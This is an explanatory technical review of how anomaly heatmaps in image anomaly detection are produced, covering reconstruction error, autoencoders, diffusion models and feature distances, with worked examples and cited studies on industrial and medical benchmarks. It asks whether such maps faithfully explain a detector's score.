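# Anomaly heatmaps as explanations: how they are made and whether they can be trusted

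## Anomaly scores, anomaly maps and what a heatmap is asked to explain

Image anomaly detection is the automatic search for images that differ from what is normal for their kind, such as a photograph of a dented bottle among photographs of undamaged ones, or a brain scan with a tumour among scans of healthy people. A program for this task, called an anomaly detector, learns what normal images look like and gives each new image an anomaly score, a number that is higher for more anomalous images. Many detectors also output a heatmap, a picture of the same scene in which warm colours mark the places that scored high. The heatmap sometimes explains the image's score, but it can also highlight a defect when the score comes from another part of the image. Inspectors and radiologists see the heatmap next to the verdict, so they can easily mistake it for an explanation in such cases.

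### Learning from normal images

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. They model normal images as following a distribution with density $p^+$ and call an image $x$ anomalous if $p^+(x) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is a small threshold. Nobody knows this density for photographs of bottles or scans of brains, so a detector has to estimate it, or a substitute for it, from examples.

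The examples are nearly always normal images, meaning images without the kind of deviation sought. Manufacturers tune their processes to produce few defective parts, so photographs of defect-free parts are plentiful and photographs of defective ones are scarce. Nobody can say beforehand which defects will occur, either (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2021, *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*). Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. More than 30 million Americans have a rare disease, but there are over 7,000 such diseases, and each affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or about 0.06% of the population (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *MedIAnomaly*). No hospital can gather enough scans of each disease to train an ordinary classifier, which needs many labelled examples of every class. Scans of healthy people are much easier to get. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues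 (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, trained their models on normal brain scans, then tested them on scans with 171 pathologies and on a separate set of strokes.

A few labelled defects can help, but they do not remove the problem, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly and a handful of examples rarely represents the whole range. Some detectors train with a few real defects, artificial ones, or unrelated pictures as stand-ins. The supposedly normal images may also include anomalies. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a machine that had already begun to wear, unnoticed, while engineers were collecting their data.

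### From a score to a verdict

The detector flags every image that scores above a threshold. Without defective images to tune on, the user sets the threshold from normal images held back from training. Suppose the scores of fifty such images run from 0.8 to 3.1. A threshold of 3.1 raises no alarm on any of the fifty, but then one odd photograph determines the threshold for every later part. A threshold that 95% of the scores fall below is less sensitive to a single image, but it raises a false alarm on roughly one good part in twenty. Bergmann and colleagues describe both rules for pixel scores. They recommend setting the threshold from normal images even when some defective ones are available, because a threshold fitted to known defects may fail on unknown ones.

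The right threshold for an anomaly score depends on how harmful false alarms and missed anomalies are. In a worked example on thyroid disease, which uses six measurements per patient instead of an image, Ruff and colleagues accept a false alarm rate of 14.8% to miss no cases. A clinic can send the flagged patients for a second test, but a production line with the same rate would pull out about one good part in seven.

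*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) sorts detectors into three families by how they compute the score. A reconstruction detector learns to redraw normal images and scores a new image $x$ by how much it differs from its redrawn version $r(x)$, typically $\|x - r(x)\|^2$. A density or distance detector scores an image by how improbable it is under a model of the normal examples, $-\log p(x)$, or by its distance from those examples. A one-class detector learns a boundary around the normal examples, often a sphere in a space of learned features $\phi(x)$, and scores an image by its squared distance from the centre, which is $\|\phi(x)\|^2$ when the centre is the origin.

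### MVTec AD

Much of the evidence on heatmaps comes from one collection of photographs, MVTec AD, which MVTec, a machine-vision company in Munich, released for research on industrial inspection. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a detector paper, still uses it as the standard benchmark. The dataset has 15 product categories, ten objects (such as bottle, cable, screw and toothbrush) and five textures (carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood). Each category is a separate problem with its own training set of normal images, ranging from 60 for the toothbrush to 391 for the hazelnut.

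The collection holds 5,354 images. The 3,629 training images are all free of defects. Of the 1,725 test images, 467 are free of defects and 1,258 show one of 73 types of damage, including scratches, dents, contamination and missing parts. Bergmann and colleagues made the defects by hand, kept them to small areas, and outlined 1,888 defective regions pixel by pixel. These outlines are called masks. Where a part is missing, the mask covers the place where it should be, and doubtful pixels at the edge of a defect count as anomalous. The masks therefore record what people judged to be wrong with each object, without reference to any detector. Because they cover only 2.7% of all test pixels, a map that marked every pixel as normal would be correct for about 97.3% of them but miss every defect. Researchers therefore compare maps with masks using measures that account for this imbalance.

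### From a map to a score

An anomaly map is an array of scores, one for each pixel or each small patch of the image, and the heatmap is its usual display. The rule that turns the array into the single anomaly score is the aggregation. The common rules are the sum, the mean and the maximum, and the choice matters more than it may seem. Take two maps of nine entries each:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

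| Aggregation | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Mean | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Image A, with its small deep scratch, scores higher under the maximum, while B, whose surface is slightly off everywhere, scores higher under the sum or the mean. The rule also determines which entries the score depends on. With the maximum, A's score depends only on the centre, and the other eight entries could all drop to zero without changing it. With the sum, the centre supplies 0.9 of 2.0, or 45%, and the other eight entries supply the rest. A heatmap of A shows the same red spot on a blue ground in both cases, although the spot accounts for the whole score under the maximum and less than half of it under the sum.

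Many industrial detectors use the maximum of the anomaly map as the image's score by default. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *StructCore* that this ignores almost everything else in the map, so a single spurious peak on a normal part can score higher than a broad, faint defect. StructCore adds to the maximum a term computed from the spread of the map's values, the mean of the highest 1%, and the map's roughness. It does not change the map, so two detectors can show the same heatmap for an image and disagree about whether the image is anomalous.

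Pooling rules that use very different amounts of an anomaly map can perform almost equally well. *Hyper-FSAD* (2026) compares ways of pooling the same map in a detector that needs only a few normal images. With one normal image per category on MVTec AD, taking the maximum gave an AUROC of 96.3%, and pooling the highest 1% of entries gave 96.5%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous image scores above a randomly chosen normal one.) Pooling a fixed ten entries did worse throughout.

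In medical imaging, the aggregation rule can be part of the task definition. The detector in *Efficient slice anomaly detection network for 3D brain MRI Volume* learns from healthy brains and flags a slice of a scan if any point in it scores high. Other detectors score the whole image directly, without a map, and a separate method then divides that score among the pixels.

### Three questions for one picture

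People want different things from a heatmap. An operator deciding whether to polish or scrap a part wants to know where the abnormal region is. An engineer judging whether the detector will work on next month's parts wants to know which pixels the score depends on. A radiologist might ask what would have to change for the image to pass as normal.

The location of the defect depends only on the part, so someone with a mask can check it without access to the detector. Checking which pixels the score depends on means changing pixels in the image and computing the score again. A second image shows what would have to change better than a region does. The brain-scan models that Bercea and colleagues compared work this way. Each produces a "pseudo-healthy" version of the patient's scan, and the anomaly map comes from comparing the two.

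Their stroke results suggest that the answers can differ even here. Models that were better at restoring healthy anatomy sometimes matched the annotated outlines of large strokes less well. According to Bercea and colleagues, this is probably because annotators often outline the whole area a stroke has affected, including healthy tissue, while a good restoration leaves the healthy tissue unchanged.

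### The scratch and the date stamp

Suppose a factory prints the date on every metal part. Its engineers train a detector on photographs of sound parts taken in March, then test it on scratched parts collected in June and sound parts left over from March. The detector has learned what March stamps look like, so the June stamps get high scores, while the faint scratches add almost nothing. It flags every scratched part and passes every sound one, which makes it perfect by the usual measures.

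Suppose this detector comes with two heatmaps. The first is red along the scratch. It has high localisation accuracy, meaning it agrees closely with a human-drawn mask of the defect, and high plausibility, meaning it looks convincing to a person. Its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the detector's score depends on, is nil, because painting out the scratch hardly changes the score. The second heatmap is red on the stamp. It misses the mask entirely and would look broken to any inspector, but it is faithful, because replacing the June stamp with a March stamp lowers the score below the threshold. The engineers could have learned only from this second heatmap that in July their detector will flag every part on the line, scratched or not.

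A heatmap for such a detector could easily show the scratch in red even if the detector ignored it, because a scratch is an edge and an ordinary edge filter would find it without using the detector. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated photographs, uses maps made without the detector as controls, including an edge map and a plain blob in the middle of the frame. Its best heatmap only matched the blob in agreement with the region that an editing tool had been asked to change. The date stamp example is also plausible. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) found one-class detectors that relied on image watermarks, and *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) warns that a detector may flag an image for the wrong reasons without any sign of it in the anomaly map.

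The terms faithfulness and plausibility come from work on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and they treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others. They argue against using human labels to test faithfulness, because labels reflect what a model ought to use, and an explanation should work just as well when the model is wrong. For the factory, this means that a match between the heatmap and the mask proves faithfulness only if the detector relies on the defect, which is what the engineers wanted to find out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, so they would rather measure faithfulness by degrees.

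Research on anomaly detection often treats the faithfulness of an explanation and its correctness as the same property. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos*, say that an explainable detector should give faithful reasons for its decisions, but they compare explainable methods by how well their maps match the MVTec AD masks. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) infers that its explanations are largely faithful because the type of anomaly they indicate agrees with the true type in 73.8% of cases, but this agreement measures correctness. The paper's better argument for faithfulness is that the explanations reuse the scores on which the detector bases its verdict. *Deciding Without Pointing* (2026) criticizes AnomalyJev, an evaluation of written explanations, for calling agreement with the ground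 truth faithfulness.

The map that best locates the true anomalies may not be the one that best shows what the model's output depends on. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies six explanation methods to reconstruction detectors for sound. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the input to which the output is most sensitive, agreed best with the true anomalies, with an F-score of 0.63. The map of reconstruction errors was the most faithful, judged by how far the error fell when the model's own reconstruction replaced the highlighted parts. This is not very surprising, since the test also measures reconstruction error.

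Most published evidence for anomaly heatmaps is about whether they show where a defect is, because defect masks exist and are easy to compare with the maps. But before trusting a detector on new parts, an engineer needs evidence of what its score depends on. We therefore need to ask of each kind of map when locating the defect also shows what the score depends on.

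## Reconstruction error as an anomaly map

A reconstruction detector subtracts its reconstruction of an image from the original, and computes both the anomaly map and the anomaly score from the difference. A heatmap of the differences therefore shows exactly what went into the score. But the map marks the defect only if the model reconstructs normal parts well and abnormal parts badly, and it may reconstruct normal parts badly or abnormal parts well.

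### Compress, rebuild, subtract

The usual model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called the code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image $\hat{x}$ of the original size. The code is the bottleneck because it is the only information about the image that the decoder receives. Zimmerer, Kohl and colleagues (2018), in *Context-encoding Variational Autoencoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, compress 4,096-pixel slices of brain scans into codes of 1,024 numbers.

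Training adjusts both halves to make the copying error small, on normal images only:

$$\min \sum_{x\ \text{normal}} \|x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|^2$$

The code is too small to store every pixel, so the network reconstructs images best when the code stores what varies between normal images, such as the size of a brain's fluid-filled cavities, and the decoder's weights store what all normal images share. Neither the code nor the weights are suited to representing a tumour. *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2020) describes the principle as learning normal anatomy by compressing and recovering healthy data, so that abnormal structures show up as faulty recoveries.

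Written out pixel by pixel, the score of a new image is

$$s(x) = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Each pixel $i$ contributes one term to the squared error, and the array of these terms is the residual map. Many detectors show the absolute difference $|x_i - \hat{x}_i|$ instead, which gives large errors less weight. A pixel off by 0.5 counts 25 times as much as a pixel off by 0.1 under the squared error, but five times as much under the absolute difference.

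The squared error also carries a statistical assumption. *ARES* (2022), a paper on scoring reconstructions, writes the residual as $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$ and treats each of its $d$ entries as Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance one. Then

$$-\log P(\varepsilon) = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{s(x)}{2}$$

and a higher score means a less likely residual. The variance is the same at every pixel, so an error of a given size is equally surprising everywhere. For a photograph of a bottle this is plainly false. The model may often misplace the rim by a pixel and almost never get the plain background wrong, so an error of 0.3 on the background ought to worry an inspector more than the same error on the rim. The residual map gives both the same colour.

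### Three equal pixels

An example small enough to work by hand shows what a residual map contains. Suppose every normal image has three pixels of equal brightness, somewhere between (1,1,1) and (3,3,3). The model is an autoencoder with a code of one number. The encoder computes the mean of the three pixels, and the decoder outputs that mean three times, so the model reconstructs every normal image perfectly.

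If damage to the third pixel changes an image from (1,1,1) to (1,1,4), the mean becomes 2, the reconstruction is (2,2,2), and the squared residuals are (1,1,4), which gives a score of 6. The map adds up to the score and is largest at the damaged pixel, but a third of the score lies on the two intact pixels. They have residuals only because the damaged pixel raised the mean from 1 to 2. With absolute differences, the map is (1,1,2), and half of it lies on intact pixels. A model that restored the image to (1,1,1) would give the squared-error map (0,0,9).

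Real autoencoders can smear errors in the same way, because each number in the code depends on much of the image and each redrawn pixel depends on the whole code. A residual therefore measures how far a pixel is from its redrawn version, but the cause may be at another pixel. Attribution methods, which divide an already computed score among the input pixels, can divide the same score of 6 differently.

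The model does worse on the input (9,9,9). The mean is 9, so the reconstruction is (9,9,9), the score is 0 and the map is blank. Yet this image is more than four times as far from the nearest normal image as (1,1,4) is. The model learned that normal pixels are equal, but nothing in its training made it learn that they lie between 1 and 3.

### Other ways of redrawing the image

Most later variants change either how the detector compares the image with its reconstruction or how the model arrives at one.

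The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows where the squared error compares single pixels. For a window $p$ of the image and the matching window $q$ of the reconstruction,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p,q) = \frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q + c_1)(2\sigma_{pq} + c_2)}{(\mu_p^2 + \mu_q^2 + c_1)(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a window's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{pq}$ the covariance of the two, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical windows score 1, and the map shows $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$. Imagine cloth with faint stripes of brightness 0.45 and 0.55, and a flaw where the stripes run the wrong way. No pixel is off by more than 0.1, so the squared residuals never exceed 0.01. The means and variances of the two windows agree but their covariance is zero, and with the customary $c_2 = 0.0009$ the SSIM map reaches about 0.85. The price is a blurrier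 outline, since each entry depends on a whole window.

A variational autoencoder adds a term to the score. Its encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for each number in the code, and training penalises distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. The penalty plus the reconstruction error estimates how improbable the whole image is. For the three-pixel model, such a term would help with (9,9,9), because a code of 9 is far outside the normal range of 1 to 3. But the penalty is one number for the whole image, so it doesn't show which pixels are anomalous. Zimmerer and colleagues complained that medical detectors therefore dropped it and scored with the reconstruction error alone. They used gradients to attribute the penalty to individual pixels, then multiplied the result by the absolute residual. On tumour and stroke scans, the product located lesions better than either factor alone.

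A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that makes images from random codes and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. AnoGAN, which Thomas Schlegl and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a GAN on normal images. It has no encoder, so for each new image it searches step by step for the code whose generated image is closest, then compares the two images. This search is slow, and their later f-AnoGAN replaces it with a trained encoder. A GAN may generate a convincing healthy brain that is not quite the patient's, and every difference between the two appears in the map. *Patched Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean absolute error on healthy scans of 0.045 for f-AnoGAN, 0.031 for a plain autoencoder and 0.013 for a diffusion model.

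Denoising models do without the bottleneck. During training they receive a normal image with added noise and learn to output the clean one. At test time a denoising autoencoder receives the image without added noise and, ideally, treats any lesion as noise and removes it. A diffusion model learns to remove noise of many strengths. At test time the detector adds noise to hide the lesion, and the model then removes that noise. Too little noise leaves the lesion visible, while too much also hides the patient's own anatomy. In *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) tested a recipe that adds a quarter of the full noise schedule, removes it in 250 steps, and averages five runs.

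Behrendt and colleagues add noise to one square patch of the slice at a time, so that the untouched surroundings guide the repair, and then stitch the repaired patches together. Working patch by patch raised agreement with the tumour outlines from 0.41 to 0.49 on the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes and ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

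### From residuals to the picture on the screen

The raw residual map is speckled, so detectors usually clean it up. Behrendt and colleagues replace each value with the median of the surrounding neighbourhood, which is five voxels wide (a voxel is a pixel of a three-dimensional scan). They then trim the outer edge of the brain, where errors are common. Finally, they mark every voxel above a threshold and delete marked segments of fewer than seven voxels.

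These steps help on tumours, but they also limit what the map can show. A median filter erases bright details that fill less than half of its window. A line one pixel wide fills only five of the 25 pixels in a 5 × 5 window, so a hairline crack would vanish from the filtered map. Its residuals would still count in a score computed from the raw map, so the filtered map would no longer add up to that score.

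The threshold determines how much of the map counts as abnormal, and the way it is chosen can make the map look better than it is. Behrendt and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best Dice score on 100 tumour scans kept separate from the test scans. According to *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), much of the literature instead picks the threshold on the test scans, which can inflate the results. Both methods need abnormal images, so a factory or hospital that has only normal images can't use them.

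### Defects that the model copies

Reconstruction detectors depend on the assumption that a model trained on normal images reconstructs only normal content well. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of normal images, but it doesn't penalise accurate reconstruction of abnormal ones, because training uses only normal images.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that the assumption fails for two simple kinds of model, building on results from the late 1980s. One is principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the $d$ directions along which the training images vary most and keeps only an image's coordinates along these. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be the $d$ directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, so that $V^T V = I$. Write an image as a row vector $a$. Its code is $aV$ and its reconstruction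 is $aVV^T$. Now choose any list $c$ of $d$ numbers and build the image $a = cV^T$. Then

$$aVV^T = cV^T V V^T = cV^T = a$$

and the error is exactly zero. Nothing limits the size of $c$, so these images can be very far from normal. Take a training image $x_i$ whose reconstruction $p_i = x_iVV^T$ lies at the edge of the cloud of reconstructions, and step outwards along the plane to $a = p_i + cV^T$. The reconstruction error of $x_i$ is at right angles to the plane, so by Pythagoras

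$$\|x_i - a\|^2 = \|x_i - p_i\|^2 + \|cV^T\|^2 \ge \|cV^T\|^2$$

A long enough step moves $a$ arbitrarily far from $x_i$ and, because it leads out of the cloud, from all the other training images too. Linear autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder are each a matrix multiplication, fail in the same way. At their optimum, the encoder's matrix is $VC$ for some invertible $C$ and the decoder's is $C^{-1}V^T$, so their product is again $VV^T$. The three-pixel model is an example with one direction, $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$, and $(9,9,9)$ lies on the line along it.

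The proof shows that such images exist, but not that scratches or tumours are among them, and most images far from the data would still get a large error. Networks in practical use are also nonlinear. Most use ReLU units, which output zero below some input value and rise in a straight line above it. Bouman and Heskes point out that no further unit switches on or off beyond the outermost training images, so the network becomes linear there and the same failure can return. When they trained small autoencoders with a one-number code on points in a plane, areas of near-zero error stretched well outside the data. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, did not extrapolate like this, but when the normal points formed two clusters, they reconstructed a band between the clusters far too well.

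Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from the MNIST dataset that compressed each image to a code of two numbers. They then searched the plane of possible codes for points with low reconstruction error and decoded them. One resulting image shared features with the training digits but was not a recognisable digit. Its error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. A network trained on 0 and 1 reconstructed a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for its best-reconstructed training image.

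Bouman and Heskes found these images by searching for them, so nobody would come across them by accident. Whether the failure occurred depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and a region of falsely low error sometimes appeared after one pass through the training data and disappeared after the next. I would not conclude from this that most autoencoders miss most defects, but an engineer with only normal images cannot tell whether their network has this failure. Bouman and Heskes advise at least running the same search before relying on an autoencoder.

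### Errors where nothing is wrong

Reconstruction error can also be high on healthy parts. No model copies an image perfectly, and the errors are largest at edges, where shifting a boundary by one pixel replaces bright pixels with dark ones or the reverse. Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.45, the area beside it 0.05, and a lesion 0.55. If the model perfectly replaces the lesion with healthy tissue, the error there is 0.10. If it shifts the tissue boundary by one pixel, the error there is 0.40. The heatmap then highlights the healthy boundary much more strongly than the lesion.

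Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) tested reconstruction-error maps in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*. They used healthy brain scans with an average brightness of 0.446 on a scale from 0 to 1, and pasted a uniform disc with a radius of 20 pixels into each test slice. To imitate a model that always removes the anomaly but blurs the image a little, they used a blurred copy of the healthy slice as the reconstruction. Even slight blurring made the maps much worse at detecting discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6, the range of most brain tissue. They also randomly shuffled the pixels inside the disc area of the healthy slice, which destroys the tissue's structure but keeps its brightness. The maps detected these patches no better than uniform grey discs, although anyone would notice a scrambled patch at once.

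When trained models reconstructed the healthy slice, they behaved much like the blur, and autoencoders with larger codes did slightly better because their copies were sharper. When the models reconstructed the slice containing the disc, as they would in a hospital, those with larger codes did worse because they copied the disc too. Performance fell most for the model with the sharpest copies. Improving the copy therefore reduces errors on healthy tissue but also makes the model copy defects. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2024), in *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis*, list the same trade-off as a known drawback of autoencoders.

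Meissen and colleagues acknowledge that pasted discs are a crude stand-in for disease, and they suspect that the problem is milder in colour photographs of industrial parts. In *MedIAnomaly*, Cai and colleagues describe an autoencoder that partly remedies the errors at edges. It estimates its own uncertainty at every pixel and scales the error accordingly, so a large error on a boundary counts for less. This drops the assumption of equal variance, but it also makes a lesion on a boundary count for less.

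### A rival that learns nothing

If residual maps mostly respond to brightness, a map of brightness alone should do about as well. Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021), in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, tried this on FLAIR scans, a type of MRI in which tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions usually look bright. Without any training, they evened out the contrast between scanners, used the scan itself as the anomaly map, and deleted specks of fewer than 20 voxels.

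This map reached Dice scores of 0.374 and 0.431 on two collections of multiple sclerosis scans. The best of the autoencoders and GANs in an earlier comparison reached 0.333 and 0.342. A more elaborate model, which estimates how probable each part of a compressed scan is, scored slightly higher than the plain scan on tumours (0.759 against 0.738) but much lower on multiple sclerosis (0.465 against 0.613). All these scores use the threshold that gave the best Dice, so they are upper limits. The models' scores came from other papers with slightly different preparation, but the gaps on multiple sclerosis are large.

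This result weakens the heatmap as an explanation. A radiologist who sees a lesion marked red on a FLAIR scan will assume that the detector compared this brain with healthy ones. But the lesion's brightness alone would produce the same heatmap, so a match with the lesion's outline is not evidence that the detector made the comparison. Meissen and colleagues suspect that the comparison contributed little and that subtracting the reconstruction made the map worse.

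The rival has limits of its own. It can find only bright anomalies, and it does poorly on T2 scans, where healthy fluid is bright as well. Behrendt and colleagues included it in their comparison on T2 scans, where their own diffusion model did best:

| Model | Dice, tumours | Dice, multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded scan, no training | 0.197 | 0.062 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.242 | 0.042 |
| Autoencoder | 0.329 | 0.071 |
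| Denoising autoencoder | 0.371 | 0.036 |
| Diffusion model | 0.407 | 0.064 |
| Patched diffusion model | 0.490 | 0.104 |

Every model beat the plain scan on tumours, so the reconstructions add something there. No method was of much use on the small lesions of multiple sclerosis, and two of the trained models did worse than the plain scan.

### Narrow codes, masks and noise

One response to copied defects is to make the bottleneck much narrower. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) starts from the extreme case of a network that copies every input exactly and so detects nothing. If a layer of $D$ numbers feeds a code of $d$ numbers, which feeds another layer of $D$ numbers, copying every input requires two weight matrices whose product is the $D \times D$ identity. That makes $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknown weights,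 and the paper concludes that no solution exists if $d < D/2$. Matrix rank gives a stronger result, because the product has rank at most $d$ and so cannot be the identity for any $d < D$.

But a network can copy a particular anomaly without being able to copy every input. The three-pixel model satisfies the condition, with $d = 1$ and $D = 3$, yet it copies (9,9,9) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes chose a code of two numbers for their digits to make this point.

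Cai, Chen and Cheng have a further argument that does not depend on exact copying. Ideally the code would hold all the information that distinguishes one normal image from another, and none about lesions. Training on normal images secures only the former, so they propose to shrink the code until its information content matches that of normal images. Their experiments with codes of different lengths gave these AUROCs, in percent:

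| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain MRI (Brain Tumor) | Brain MRI (BraTS2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5 | 48.6 | 86.5 | 80.5 |
| 32 | 62.8 | 52.5 | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 56.4 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 61.3 | 70.8 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 66.5 | 59.4 | 36.6 | 72.8 |

Shortening the code helps a lot on chest X-rays, where a code of 128 numbers did no better than chance on one collection. But the best length varies between collections, and the table can show it only because the test images include labelled disease. Someone with only normal scans would have to guess the best length.

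On BraTS2021, the only one of the four datasets with lesion outlines in this test, shrinking the code from 16 numbers to one lowered the AUROC of the scores by ten points but barely changed how well the maps located tumours. Their best possible Dice was 0.39 with 16 numbers and 0.41 with one. A decoder given a single number can draw little more than a standard brain, lighter or darker, so this result fits the suspicion that the map was mostly marking bright tissue.

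Masking hides part of the image, so the model has to predict it from the surroundings and cannot copy it. In the three-pixel model, each pixel can be hidden in turn and predicted as the mean of the other two. For (1,1,4) the predictions are 2.5, 2.5 and 1, and the squared residuals are (2.25, 2.25, 9). The intact pixels still account for a third of the total, because the damaged pixel is used to predict them. This map can then be used to choose what to hide. Its largest entry is at the third pixel, and hiding only that pixel while keeping the others as they are gives (0,0,9), which correctly marks only the damaged pixel.

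*IterMask3D* (2025) applies this idea to whole brain scans, refining the mask over several rounds and guiding the model with some of the scan's fine structure. It reduced false alarms on normal tissue and matched or beat earlier unsupervised methods, but did worse than networks trained on scans with outlined lesions. Masking does not help with (9,9,9), because its pixels predict one another perfectly. When a change affects the whole image evenly, the model has no normal surroundings to work from.

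The kind of noise used to train a denoising model determines what it learns to remove. Kascenas and colleagues found that noise drawn separately for each pixel works badly, because removing it takes little more than local smoothing, which leaves tumours in place. Noise that shifted the whole slice at once also did badly. They got better results by drawing noise on a coarse 16 × 16 grid and enlarging it to the slice's 128 × 128 pixels, which gives soft blobs about eight pixels wide. A denoising autoencoder trained on these blobs matched or beat far more complicated models at finding tumours, and the same settings carried over from MRI to CT. The model removes what resembles its training noise, which may be why the denoising autoencoder in Behrendt and colleagues' comparison did well on tumours but came last on the small lesions of multiple sclerosis.

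### Brain and retina scans in 2026

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, tested three recent models that use residuals, two of them diffusion models, on T2 scans of 312 tumour patients. They set each threshold on separate scans, to allow an average of 20 cubic centimetres of falsely marked tissue per patient. The Dice scores were about 0.5. They then repeated the comparison under thousands of reasonable protocols, varying the allowed amount of falsely marked tissue and the averaging method, among other things. Each model had the highest Dice score in at least a quarter of these runs, so a ranking of such maps by Dice under a single protocol depends as much on the protocol as on the models.

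They also found that one model's maps had been exported with two axes of the scan swapped by mistake, so the red regions were in the wrong places. The voxel AUROC, which depends on where the map is high, fell from 0.936 to 0.616. The AUROC for deciding which slices contain a tumour stayed at 0.915, because that decision uses only the highest value in each slice. Accurate decisions about slices are therefore no evidence that a heatmap marks the right place.

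The copied defect also occurs in ordinary clinical images that were not specially sought out. In *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection*, Haghighi, Gholami and colleagues (2026) studied optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They froze three large networks that others had trained on general photographs or retinal scans, and trained only a simple decoder to redraw normal retinas from the networks' features. These detectors missed more than nine in ten diseased scans. Haghighi and colleagues explain that such networks can represent almost any visual content, so the decoder redraws disease nearly as well as healthy tissue and leaves no residual.

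They then trained the networks further on 48,286 normal scans and deliberately distorted copies of them, teaching the model to reconstruct the original from each distorted copy. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.921, but on a second collection, with outlines of fluid in the retina, its residual map reached a Dice of only 0.242. The last training step, which gave errors inside the retina more weight than errors in the background, had more than doubled the Dice, from 0.091, but barely raised the AUROC, from 0.910.

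Another remedy is to measure the error between learned features instead of pixels. *MedIAnomaly* reports that detectors that reconstruct features tend to do better than those that reconstruct pixels, because anomalies differ more from normal images in feature space, but that they lose the exact outline of small lesions. Haghighi and colleagues compared each patch's features with those of patches from normal scans, without redrawing the scan. This raised the Dice score for all three networks, most of all for the one trained on retinal scans, including diseased ones (from 0.220 to 0.397). That network could redraw disease too well for its residuals to show it, but its features still differed between diseased and healthy tissue. The outlines cover only fluid, so under either method a map that correctly marks other kinds of damage is penalized for it.

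## Distances between learned features as an anomaly map

Most of the strongest recent industrial detectors compare learned features, whereas older ones compared pixels. They run the image through a network pretrained on photographs, then measure how far each patch's features lie from those of normal patches. The resulting feature-distance map usually locates defects much better than a residual map does. But a high value means only that the features at that location are unusual, and those features can depend on pixels far outside it.

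### Why features replaced pixels

The network is typically a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures, into a thousand categories. Each layer outputs a grid, and each cell holds a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that describes one part of the image. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to textures and parts of objects. An anomaly detector keeps the network's weights frozen and uses only the feature vectors, not the predicted category.

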